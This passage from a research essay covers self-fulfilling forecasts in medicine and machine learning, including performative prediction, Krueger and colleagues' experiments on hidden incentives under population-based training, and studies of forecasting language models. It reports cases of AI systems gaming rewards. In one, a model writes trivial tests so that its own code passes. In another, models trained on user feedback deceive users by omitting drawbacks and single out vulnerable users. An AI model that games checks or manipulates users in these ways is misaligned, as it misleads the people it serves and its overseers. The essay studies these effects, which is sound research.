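| Survival; treat patients with good forecasts | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre is in the top row. Its patients with good forecasts get the same care as before, so the gap in outcomes between the groups can widen only if the other patients do worse.

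These results hold for one yes-or-no feature, a fixed cutoff and an unchanged mix of patients. The researchers varied the strength of the treatment and of the feature in a simulation to see how large the effect might be. The simulation produced harmful models without extreme treatment effects, and some of them raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The study used no patient data, so it doesn't show how many deployed models do this. But doctors do use forecasts in this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, exists partly to spare patients with poor prospects a treatment doctors expect to be futile.

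*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar case involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to patients whose forecast survival is below 10 per cent, a group that could include people who have had stem-cell transplants. Survival among these patients might then worsen because they no longer get ECMO. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would have no records showing this.

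A model can also look less accurate than it is when its warnings lead to effective treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) simulates this with a published health-record model. When the model flagged a patient who had received no treatment in the data, the simulation gave that patient treatment with some probability, and the treatment prevented the bad outcome with some further probability. As both probabilities approached one, the model's measured accuracy dropped sharply, though its ability to recognise patients in danger had not changed. A hospital that judged the model by its measured accuracy might therefore withdraw it even though it was helping patients.

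### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

The best evidence from real patients concerns doctors' forecasts. When a patient is resuscitated after their heart stops but remains in a coma, doctors examine reflexes, brain activity and scans over the next few days to judge whether the patient will wake. If the prognosis is poor, the doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2021) describes such a case, involving a 62-year-old man called Hans, and notes that the decision can be highly reasonable. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn that it was, because the hospital's records show a poor prognosis followed by a death either way.

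This can happen even if the forecast did not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which cause the death of a patient who would otherwise have survived, from "operative" ones, which change only how an inevitable death comes about. Both look the same in the records, so no one can determine from the records how many of the deaths were avoidable.

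In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the number by asking experts. They studied 2,391 patients who arrived unresponsive at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. The outcome under continued treatment was uncertain for 1,431 of them. Of these, 867 had died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest, where doctors might have held back treatment less visibly. Thirty-eight specialists reviewed the cases in groups of three or four, and each independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

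In 913 cases, or 64 per cent, at least one expert put that chance at 1 per cent or more. This count uses a low threshold and includes cases where only one expert's estimate met it. All the experts agreed on a chance of at least 1 per cent in 227 cases, at least 5 per cent in 70, and at least 10 per cent in 18. The median estimate was below 1 per cent. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than those who worked elsewhere. The study shows that specialists disagree about many of these deaths, but it can't establish how many patients would have lived.

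Patients whose doctors did not withdraw care early offer a more direct test. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after their arrest and kept life support for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome and 68 were severely disabled or dead. The researchers counted four bad signs: missing pupil and corneal reflexes, a severely abnormal brain-wave recording, no brain response to nerve stimulation, and a high blood level of an enzyme released by damaged nerve cells. Sixteen patients had at least two of these signs at their last tests within 14 days, and none of them had a good outcome.

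Sixteen patients is a small sample. Even if one in five such patients could recover, there would be about a 3% chance that none of the sixteen did. But the paper cites larger studies from South Korea and Italy, where doctors in the settings studied rarely or never withdrew care, and these also found no false alarms with pairs of signs. The German study excluded 39 patients because doctors had withdrawn care early, and these patients had signs as bad as or worse than those of the patients who did poorly under full treatment. So the loop does not explain all of these forecasts' accuracy, and the worst combinations of signs do predict a bad outcome.

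However, those combinations identified only about a quarter of the patients who did badly, and timing mattered. Using a patient's first brain-wave recording in the two weeks instead of the last raised the false-alarm rate from zero to 10 per cent, and using the first reflex test raised it from 3 to 18 per cent. Doctors make most decisions to withdraw care between the third and tenth day, when more of the patients who look hopeless could still recover. Mistakes made that early are also more likely to remain hidden.

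Some clinical trials now try to limit this problem. Under the protocol for a trial of fever control after cardiac arrest, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025), an outside physician waits at least 72 hours before making a prognosis. The physician doesn't know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice about withdrawing care. Not knowing the treatment keeps the physician's hopes for it from affecting the prognosis, but the prognosis can still influence what the family and the doctors decide.

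### Retraining until the forecast stops moving

A hospital that notices its model has become inaccurate will usually retrain it on recent patients. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls the simplest version of this retraining "repeated risk minimisation". Developers deploy a model, collect the data that follow, fit the model that would have done best on those data, deploy that one, and repeat.

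At the ticket site, where f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7), the forecast that best fits the latest batch of concerts is the share that sold out. If the site starts at 0.5, 64 per cent sell out. It then announces 0.64, and 68.2 per cent sell out. The next forecasts are 0.682, 0.695 and 0.698. Each round shrinks the distance from 0.70 to three tenths of what it was, so after five rounds the forecast is within a tenth of a percentage point of 70 per cent.

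Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single self-consistent model, at this kind of steady rate, when

ε < γ ÷ β.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The loss, which is the penalty that training minimises, must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, so that each batch of data has a single best model. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change, so that a small shift in the data has a limited effect on the next model. For a single forecast under the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, and the condition requires the slope of the reaction function to stay between −1 and 1, as the ticket site's slope of 0.3 does.

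Hardt and Mendler-Dünner regard this theorem as the algorithmic counterpart of the 1954 existence proofs because it gives a procedure for finding a stable model. The theorem also covers models too crude to be right about every case. Such a model stops changing when it is the best available fit to the data it produces, which is a weaker form of self-consistency than being correct.

Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that the theorem guarantees nothing if any of the three conditions fails. The forecasts may still settle with retraining, but they may also swing back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the event is certain to happen if the forecast is below one half and certain not to happen otherwise, so retraining produces forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

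A hospital alarm can behave similarly. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients with a certain pattern of symptoms deteriorate if untreated and 20 per cent if treated, and that doctors treat anyone whose forecast risk is above 40 per cent. A model fitted to untreated patients predicts 60 per cent, so doctors treat the next group, and 20 per cent deteriorate. The retrained model predicts 20 per cent, so doctors stop treating, and 60 per cent deteriorate. If the model is retrained on each new group, every second update leads doctors to withdraw a treatment that works, even though each update correctly summarises the latest data. No forecast can match the outcome it leads to, because 20 per cent of patients deteriorate when the forecast is above the cutoff and 60 per cent deteriorate otherwise.

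Even when outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts, too strong a response can make retraining unstable. Suppose the real chance falls twelve points for every ten points added to the forecast, and the self-consistent forecast is 0.5. Retraining from 0.55 then gives 0.44, 0.572 and 0.414, swinging wider each time. Training on the two latest batches together damps the swings, giving 0.44, 0.506, 0.532, 0.477 and 0.494. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems, and they find that it gets there faster in standard tests.

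### Why training treats the outcome as fixed

None of these procedures leads the ticket site to 0.85, the forecast with the best expected score. The reason lies in how training calculates an improvement. The expected Brier penalty for announcing p is

p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p),

and its slope, which shows how the penalty changes as the forecast rises, has two parts:

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The left-hand part comes from the forecast's error, the right-hand part comes from the forecast's effect on how predictable the event is, and both affect which forecast maximises the score.

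Ordinary supervised training computes only the left-hand part. By the time the developers update the model, the outcome is a 1 or a 0 in a file. The program calculates how the penalty for that recorded outcome would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different, but not whether the outcome would have been different too. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant in this calculation. Recorded outcomes don't need one, because the file contains no information about how the forecast affected sales.

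At 0.70 the left-hand part is zero, so training leaves the forecast unchanged, although the right-hand part, −0.12, means that a higher forecast would score better. At 0.85 the two parts are 0.21 and −0.21. They cancel, so a score-maximiser stops there. Training uses only the left-hand part, 0.21, so it would lower the forecast even if the model started at this best-scoring exaggeration.

Training in small steps also avoids some of the wild swings. Each step moves the forecast only part of the way towards the latest frequency, so a strong but smooth opposing reaction slows the forecast down instead of making it overshoot.

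This protection comes from the update rule. Policy gradients don't provide it, and neither does selection among whole models. A commenter on *Predictors as Agents*, an essay about the same question, observes that keeping the best of many random settings of a model would favour predictable futures.

### Several futures and no plan

When there is more than one self-consistent forecast, the first forecast determines which one retraining reaches, regardless of the score. The bank-run example in the previous section had three self-consistent forecasts, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper retrains on what its readers do, its forecast moves away from 0.6 because the reaction function's slope is greater than 1 there. Starting at 0.61, the forecast rises to 0.612, then 0.615, and comes within a percentage point of 0.9 after about two dozen rounds. Starting at 0.59, it falls to 0.1. A difference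 of two percentage points in the initial guess therefore determines whether the bank will probably fail.

*Predictors as Agents* describes a hypothetical system that learns to predict what a camera in an AI laboratory will show next. The researchers consult it about hiring and research plans, so its predictions alter what happens in the laboratory. A powerful enough system would learn this and would have to give answers that stay true once people have heard them. In a complicated world many answers would qualify, and some would be easier to get right than others. The essay originally concluded that the system would output the one on which it scored best.

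Its example involves two colleagues, Alice and Bob. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. Either prediction would come true, and according to the essay's original argument, the system would choose whichever outcome was simpler to predict. In an extreme case, it might find a speech that makes listeners behave very predictably.

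The author later added a note at the top saying that the argument is wrong. Suppose the system predicts future A with probability 0.7 and future B with probability 0.3, and whichever it predicts then happens. The data it learns from will contain 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, which matches what it already predicts. Training improves how well the system describes A and B, but it doesn't change their proportions, even if B is much easier to predict in detail. The author now expects such a system to end with a mixture of self-consistent answers, weighted towards those that are simple for its learning method.

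The correction seems right for the case it describes, in which each answer brings about its own future without fail. A small change to that case matters. Let a system answer A or B each time, at random, in proportion to how often it expects each to occur. When it answers A, A follows 99 times in 100 and B once. When it answers B, B always follows. If it gives B with frequency f, then B occurs with frequency

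f + 0.01(1 − f),

which is larger than f unless f is already 1. A learner that matches its answers to what it has seen will therefore give B a little more often, and B will occur more often still. It may believe that its answers have no effect on events. It has no plan and compares no futures, and it ends up answering B every time.

The speed of this drift depends on how the system learns. If developers retrain it each round on only the latest data, A's share shrinks by 1 per cent a round. Starting from equal shares, A falls to a quarter of all answers after 69 rounds and below 1 per cent after 390. If the system gives equal weight to its whole history, each new round counts for less than the one before. Halving A's share then takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds as the system has already had, so in practice the early data determine A's share.

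The drift does favour predictability, though indirectly. If B also failed 2 times in 100, with A occurring instead, the system would settle at giving B a third of the time and A, the more reliable of the two, two thirds of the time. The more reliably an answer makes itself true, the more examples of it end up in the data. So part of the essay's original fear still holds after its correction, though the effect comes from a kind of natural selection among answers rather than from a system that picks the best one.

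Several of these worries appear in Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic*, about a forecasting system built to be as accurate as possible, whose answers people use to invest and vote. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* looks for actual cases of each problem in the story. The problems include self-fulfilling prophecies ("If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise"), pressure to make the world more predictable, and rewards for people who cause surprises that only they could foresee. Retraining alone can produce self-fulfilling prophecies, but deliberate pressure towards predictability requires something that compares answers by their scores, and profitable surprises require forecasters who can also act.

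A system can also reach a self-fulfilling answer without a detailed model of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a system that merely treats some predictor as always right. To work out what that predictor would say, the system looks for a statement that will be true once made, which is a self-consistent forecast.

### When the starting point decides

Even a system with no preference among futures, and so no incentive to deceive anyone, can bring about a bad one. If the cancer centre lowered its cutoff to 0.3, there would be two self-consistent forecasts for patients with fast-growing tumours, and retraining would confirm either one. The centre would treat these patients if the model predicted a 0.4 chance of survival, and 40 per cent would survive, but if it predicted 0.2, they would go untreated and only 20 per cent would survive.

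Suppose the centre fits its first model to 20 such patients, all of them treated. The true survival rate is 40 per cent, but there is a one-in-four chance that six or fewer survive. The model would then forecast 0.3 or less, the centre would stop treating the whole group, and every later patient's outcome would seem to confirm the forecast. With 100 patients in the first sample, the chance of this falls to about one in forty. Nobody chooses this result, but it often isn't random. As van Amsterdam and colleagues note, if a group of patients received poor care in the past, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for them, and doctors who withhold treatment on that basis will keep the outcomes poor.

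*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and drawing on cases where doctors continued treatment despite a bad forecast. This would help where such cases exist, but the cancer centre has none left, so reweighting its records can't show what treatment would have done. Finding out requires treating patients despite the model's bad forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give the model to a randomly chosen group of caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They observe that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance, which wouldn't reveal the harm.

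Such a trial would also show how a passive predictor differs in practice from one that maximises its score. If the centre learned that 40 per cent of treated patients survive and reset the forecast to 0.4, ordinary retraining would keep it at 0.4. A score-maximiser would return to 0.2, because a group in which 80 per cent die is easier to predict, with an expected penalty of 0.16 instead of 0.24.

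## An experiment in which selecting the best predictors rewarded changing the data

Ordinary retraining doesn't reward a forecaster for changing the outcome, but developers seldom rely on one training run. They train several models, compare their scores and keep the best, and this comparison can reward effects that each model's own training did not reward. The workshop paper *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, warned that online training with meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes another, could give a learner a hidden incentive to change its own data. The full study by Krueger and colleagues contains two small tests for this incentive and a simulated news site.

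### A wrong guess that makes the next one easier

The supervised test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step the predictor guesses two numbers, A and B, and its penalty is the squared error. Both numbers are random draws from bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, so the best guess for each is zero. B always has variance 1. A has variance σ² unless the predictor's guess for B on the previous step was above 0.5, in which case A is exactly zero.

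A guess of b for B has an expected squared error of 1 + b², so going above 0.5 costs at least 0.25. One step later it saves σ² on A. Influencing the data therefore pays if σ² is more than 0.25 and something counts the later saving. With σ² = 1, and a guess for B of either 0 or just over 0.5, the expected penalties over four steps are:

| Guess for B | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
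| Always 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Over 0.5 once, then 0 | 2.25 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7.25 |
| Always over 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 6 |

On any single step, a guess of zero is better by 0.25, whatever the predictor guessed before. Gradient descent works on single steps, so it pulls the guess for B back towards zero to reduce the current error. It doesn't take into account that the guess can lead to a lower error on A, because that effect comes a step later, when it is treated as part of the given data. A predictor passes the test if it keeps guessing near zero and fails to the extent that it guesses above 0.5.

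### Copying the best over the worst

Population-based training adds an outer loop around gradient descent. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced it as a way to tune a model's settings during training. Krueger and colleagues used the following version.

1. Many learners train in parallel, each by ordinary gradient descent, for an interval of T steps.
2. The program measures how well each learner did on the last step of the interval.
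3. It overwrites the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, including both their parameters and their settings.
4. It randomly perturbs the settings, here the learning rate, and starts the next interval.

At the third step, a learner that guessed 0.6 for B on the previous step, and still does, has an expected penalty of 1.36, while one that guesses zero has an expected penalty of 2. The program copies the first learner's parameters, including its guess of 0.6, regardless of why it did better.

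Gradient descent supplies the variation that this selection acts on, because random examples keep moving the guess. Suppose each update moves the guess for B a tenth of the way towards the latest value of B. The guess will then be above 0.5 about 1.5 per cent of the time by chance, so a population of ten will usually contain no such learner, while a population of a thousand will contain about fifteen. Gradient descent also pulls these high guesses back down. On average, a guess of 0.6 falls below 0.5 after two updates and to about 0.2 after ten, so selection has to act quickly to preserve it.

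The results fit this account. Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never failed the test, but those trained with population-based training often did, and more often when the population was large and selections were frequent.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

The second test replaces the predictor with a reinforcement learner that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next.

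| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2, even though defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in every round. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner with a policy gradient that gave no weight to future rewards, so it was meant to be myopic and defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it shows that something has taught the learner to give up immediate reward for more reward later.

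Without an outer loop, the learners defected as intended. Population-based training produced cooperation, again mostly with large populations and short intervals. It did so even when selection took place after every step (T = 1), which is surprising because selection then uses only one round's reward. The explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and so tends to get a higher reward now than a habitual defector.

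Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and score 0. If one switches to defecting, it scores 1/2, and the program copies it over another learner. On the next round, the new copy scores 1/2 because its own last move was cooperative, but the original defector scores −1/2 because its last move was to defect. By the rewards in the table, both score −1/2 on the round after that, and selection starts to replace them with cooperators.

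Two further experiments separated this effect from longer foresight. In one, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that added up rewards over the whole interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected of a process that learns from delayed rewards. Short intervals therefore encourage failure under population-based training, while a one-step interval prevents it under the policy gradient, so developers can't make selection safe just by shortening or lengthening the interval.

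The other experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, here by averaging the rewards that followed it. The learner usually picked the action with the higher average but chose at random a tenth of the time. Ten of 30 learners cooperated most of the time, although the method gave no weight to future rewards. An occasional defection during a run of cooperation earns 1/2 and raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the one for cooperating, the learner defects repeatedly, earns −1/2 each time, and the average falls again. Both averages stayed near −0.07 in these runs, and the pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, because from an ordinary start the learner always settled on defection.

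### Moving learners between copies of the environment

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If N is larger than the selection interval, no learner returns to a copy before the program next compares scores. A learner that guesses above 0.5 for B still takes the 0.25 penalty, but the benefit goes to the learner that follows it into that copy.

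Swapping also gives the benefit to a competitor, which puts a learner at a disadvantage because selection depends on relative scores. In the dilemma, swapping turns a game against one's past self into a game against other learners. A lone defector among cooperators enters a copy that a cooperator has just left, and scores 1/2 each round. The learner that enters the copy the defector has just left scores −1. Selection therefore spreads defection, the behaviour the test was meant to produce.

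| Learner in the dilemma test | Without swapping | With swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient alone | Almost always defects | No change needed |
| Population-based training | Often cooperates with large populations and short intervals | Close to policy gradient alone, with exceptions in small populations |
| Outer policy gradient | Cooperates only if T is above 1 | Much less cooperation |
| Q-learning | 10 of 30 mostly cooperate | None mostly cooperates |

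The worst exception was with ten learners and selection after every step, where cooperation remained as high as 20 per cent. Swapping also reduced failures in the supervised test to nearly the level seen with gradient descent alone.

### A simulated news site

The tests are deliberately so simple that any learner able to find the incentive should act on it. The news simulation is closer to a real product, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article the user will click, and the site uses that prediction to choose the top article. Users of that type then become more or less loyal to the site, depending on how much they like that type of article. In this simulation, seeing the article also makes them more interested in its topic.

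The network can therefore become more accurate without becoming better at prediction. Suppose a site could predict 80 per cent of clicks by one group of readers and 50 per cent of clicks by another group of equal size. Its overall accuracy would be 65 per cent. If the second group left, accuracy would rise to 80 per cent, even though the site's predictions for the first group had not improved.

Krueger and colleagues compared 20 networks trained separately with 20 trained using population-based training, which replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. They ran 20 trials of each with matching random seeds. Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the user base and the users' interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left.

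The researchers built the simulation so that users would drift even without selection. Selection changed how fast and how far they drifted. Networks under selection had caused more change than equally accurate networks without it when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly good predictors exploited the effect. The comparison is imperfect because drift itself raises accuracy, so two networks with the same accuracy may not be equally good at predicting. The pattern also depended on the settings. It held when the user types began in roughly equal numbers and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

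Context swapping didn't help here. With 20 copies and an interval of ten, no network returned to a site before the next selection, so the rotation was long enough. But the sites had diverged, so a network that had learned one site's readers then had to predict another's. Swapping mostly slowed learning in networks that were not under selection, and had no clear effect on drift in those that were. Krueger and colleagues conclude that swapping is unsuitable when the best behaviour differs between environments. Swapping on a real news site would face a more basic difficulty, because groups of readers talk to one another and so are not independent copies.

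### Later experiments with language models

No one appears to have published a version of these tests in which language models affect the events they forecast and developers then select the most accurate models. Several newer experiments cover parts of the question.

A programming task in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the supervised test. A language model first wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct test cases, whether or not they covered the problem well, and then for code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the first step with the reward from the second, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. With myopic training, where each step learned only from its own reward, the model earned less in training but its code did better on separate, high-quality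 tests. So a language model can learn to make its own next task easier, and myopic training can prevent this. The behavior was easier to encourage here than in the supervised test, where the model has to give something up in the first step, because writing trivial test cases didn't reduce its reward.

That protection holds only while the reward for a step ignores what happens afterwards. In another task, Farquhar and colleagues scored the first step by having a frozen model finish the job, and the undesired strategy returned. Choosing among several myopically trained models by their total reward could similarly reward delayed effects, since the total includes the gains from easy tests.

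Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied models that could change the people who rated them. In one setting, a simulated user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The trained model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic. In a therapy-like setting, models learned to single out vulnerable users even when these were only 2 per cent of the total. The researchers evaluated the saved version of the model (the checkpoint) with the highest reward, "as would be chosen in practice". But training had already optimised the model directly for high ratings, so the experiment doesn't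 show how much choosing that checkpoint contributed to the behaviour.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) have now applied population-based training to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained groups of eight models on puzzles, mathematics, programming and simulated office tasks, replacing models that fell well behind with copies of stronger ones. On the puzzles, average test accuracy from a well-tuned start was 77.6 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent for eight independent runs. From a poor start, it was 76.4 per cent, compared with 40.9 per cent. Copying alone, without changing the settings, reached 70.1 per cent from the poor start, so selection accounted for much of the improvement.

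None of this rewarded the models for steering anything, because Xu and colleagues compared them on a fixed set of validation tasks. A model's answer to one puzzle couldn't make the next one easier. The method would resemble the news simulation if a company replaced the validation set with clicks from the users each model had been serving.

### From toy populations to checkpoints and products

Selection can act like an agent even if none of the models does. By Kenton and colleagues' test, described earlier, a system is an agent if changing how its actions affect the world would change how it behaves. If the supervised test rewarded guesses below −0.5 instead of above 0.5, a population under selection would drift downwards instead of upwards, while a single learner under gradient descent would still guess near zero. By this test, the agent is the population together with the procedure that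 copies its members, and a model that the procedure produces may be just a fixed number.

Selection can also produce a model that itself aims for a higher score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as a process in which patterns of computation gain influence when the behaviour they cause gets them selected. Both a habit of guessing 0.6 and a general tendency to look for whatever raises the score can spread this way. According to the essay, broader tendencies should do better when training is varied, because a model in a new situation may have no specific habit that fits it. Selection in this sense also includes developers' choices, such as repeatedly adjusting a model and checking it on held-out evaluations.

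Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated successive generations of AI systems selected by test score, where some traits scored well but did harm. When a tenth of the available traits came from a cluster of this harmful kind, such traits made up about 32 per cent of those in the final population. The other clusters also contained some harmful traits, so selection does not account for the whole difference. The simulated traits are abstract and cannot alter the test, so the result supports only the general point that selection spreads whatever scores well.

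The ticket site shows how selection could favour exaggeration in a product, even when the advantage might be too small for the developers to notice. There, exaggerating a forecast from 0.70 to 0.85 lowers the expected Brier penalty by only 0.009. If each version publishes forecasts for its own 100 concerts, an exaggerating version will outscore one that doesn't exaggerate about 60 per cent of the time, so a single comparison would be weak evidence that exaggeration improves the score. But suppose the site compares a large population of versions in pairs and replaces each loser with a copy of the winner. If a tenth of the versions exaggerate at first, more than half will after 12 rounds, and about 90 per cent after 22.

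Real candidates differ in much more than this. A version that aimed at 0.70 but missed by 15 points, as often above as below, would lose as much on average as the exaggeration gains. Selection among models of unequal skill would therefore mostly reward skill, and influence would matter more once the candidates were about equally skilled. Similarly, in the news simulation, the extra drift appeared only among the more accurate networks.

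The number of rounds of selection matters too. A company that picks the best of 16 checkpoints once can only pick a behaviour that one of them already has. The tests selected repeatedly, from populations of up to a thousand, and changing a single parameter could produce the favoured behaviour. Choosing a checkpoint once applies much weaker pressure, but a company that updates a product every week and always builds on the version with the best live results is also selecting repeatedly.

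When each version serves its own users, its score includes the effects of its own answers. A site could instead publish one version's forecasts and score the others' forecasts on the same concerts without showing those forecasts to users. If the published forecast is 0.70, an unpublished candidate that forecasts 0.85 has an expected penalty of about 0.233 and loses to an honest candidate, whose expected penalty is 0.210. This removes the reward for influence, though the published forecasts still affect the outcomes. Bengio and colleagues' design goes further and bars developers from using deployment results to choose checkpoints.

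## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to forecast events

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to forecast news events by rewarding them for accurate probabilities. These models are oracles of the kind described in the first section, and their reward is the negative Brier score. But this reward encourages a model to influence events only if people read its answers before the events happen and the training method credits those answers for their influence.

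### From a question to an update

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on 10,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, then gave the model the question and news headlines from before that date. A typical question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press conference.

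The model writes several answers to the same question (four in the standard version of the method), each with some reasoning followed by a probability. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program reads the probability p from each answer and computes the reward −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An answer without a readable probability gets −1, the lowest possible reward.

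The program then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the four answers from that answer's own reward. It updates the model's parameters so that the words in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage become less likely, then moves to the next question. The program uses the questions in chronological order and only once each, because on a second pass the model would already have learned what happened.

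Suppose the four answers state 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 for an event with a true probability of 0.7.

| Stated probability | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.01 | −0.65 |
| 0.65 | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.01 | +0.30 |
| 0.85 | +0.08 | −0.22 | −0.01 | +0.40 |

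The update on any single question favours one end of the range, depending on what happened, but the average update over many such questions favours the two answers nearest to 0.7.

The last column shows what happens under the usual form of the algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes the update about equally large whether or not the event happens. If an event has a probability of 0.7, the updates mostly raise the forecast, and the less frequent updates that lower it are no longer large enough to compensate. Turtel and colleagues saw this effect in their models. With the division, 39.3 per cent of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9 per cent without it. The model trained without the division sometimes switched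 between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, which the researchers reduced by deducting reward for it.

So a training method can push forecasts towards certainty even when the forecasts have no effect on events. Anyone who suspects a forecaster of exaggerating its published forecasts to steer outcomes would first have to rule out this simpler explanation.

The researchers trained the best model with another algorithm, ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. They used about 100,000 training questions, most of them generated automatically. They then tested the model on 1,265 Polymarket questions, combining seven answers to each. All the prediction dates in the test came after the last training question was settled.

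| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat a much larger one but remained well behind the market. In a simulation where it bet one share on every question, it still made a $52 profit on a total stake of $433, almost entirely on questions where the market price was between 40 and 60 per cent.

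### Newer systems, and how they compare with people

Later projects used larger models and more evidence. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes work from March 2026 by the forecasting company Mantic, which trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Other AI agents had researched each question beforehand. The model described several scenarios for when the event might happen and gave each a weight, and a program used these to calculate the chance of it happening by the deadline. On a scale where 0 means always saying 50 per cent and 100 means perfect foresight, training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Without the research and the scenario tools, the gain was about three points instead of seven.

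*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for evidence as well as forecast. The model found its own sources on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions, with filters to block anything published after each question's cutoff date. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per answer. In the same set-up, it outscored four leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which was about a year old by then.

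Some developers reward correct answers as well as calibrated probabilities. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model on questions that ask for a name or a phrase, and found that the Brier reward worked better with an extra point for each correct answer. With the extra point, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4 per cent of the time. If people read a forecaster's answers, such a bonus would also increase the reward for naming an outcome that the answer helps to bring about.

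The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on standard questions. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 50 points for always answering 50 per cent and 100 for perfect foresight. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, typically score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, and ordinary human forecasters 62.8 on average (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). The superforecasters answered different questions from the AI systems, in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

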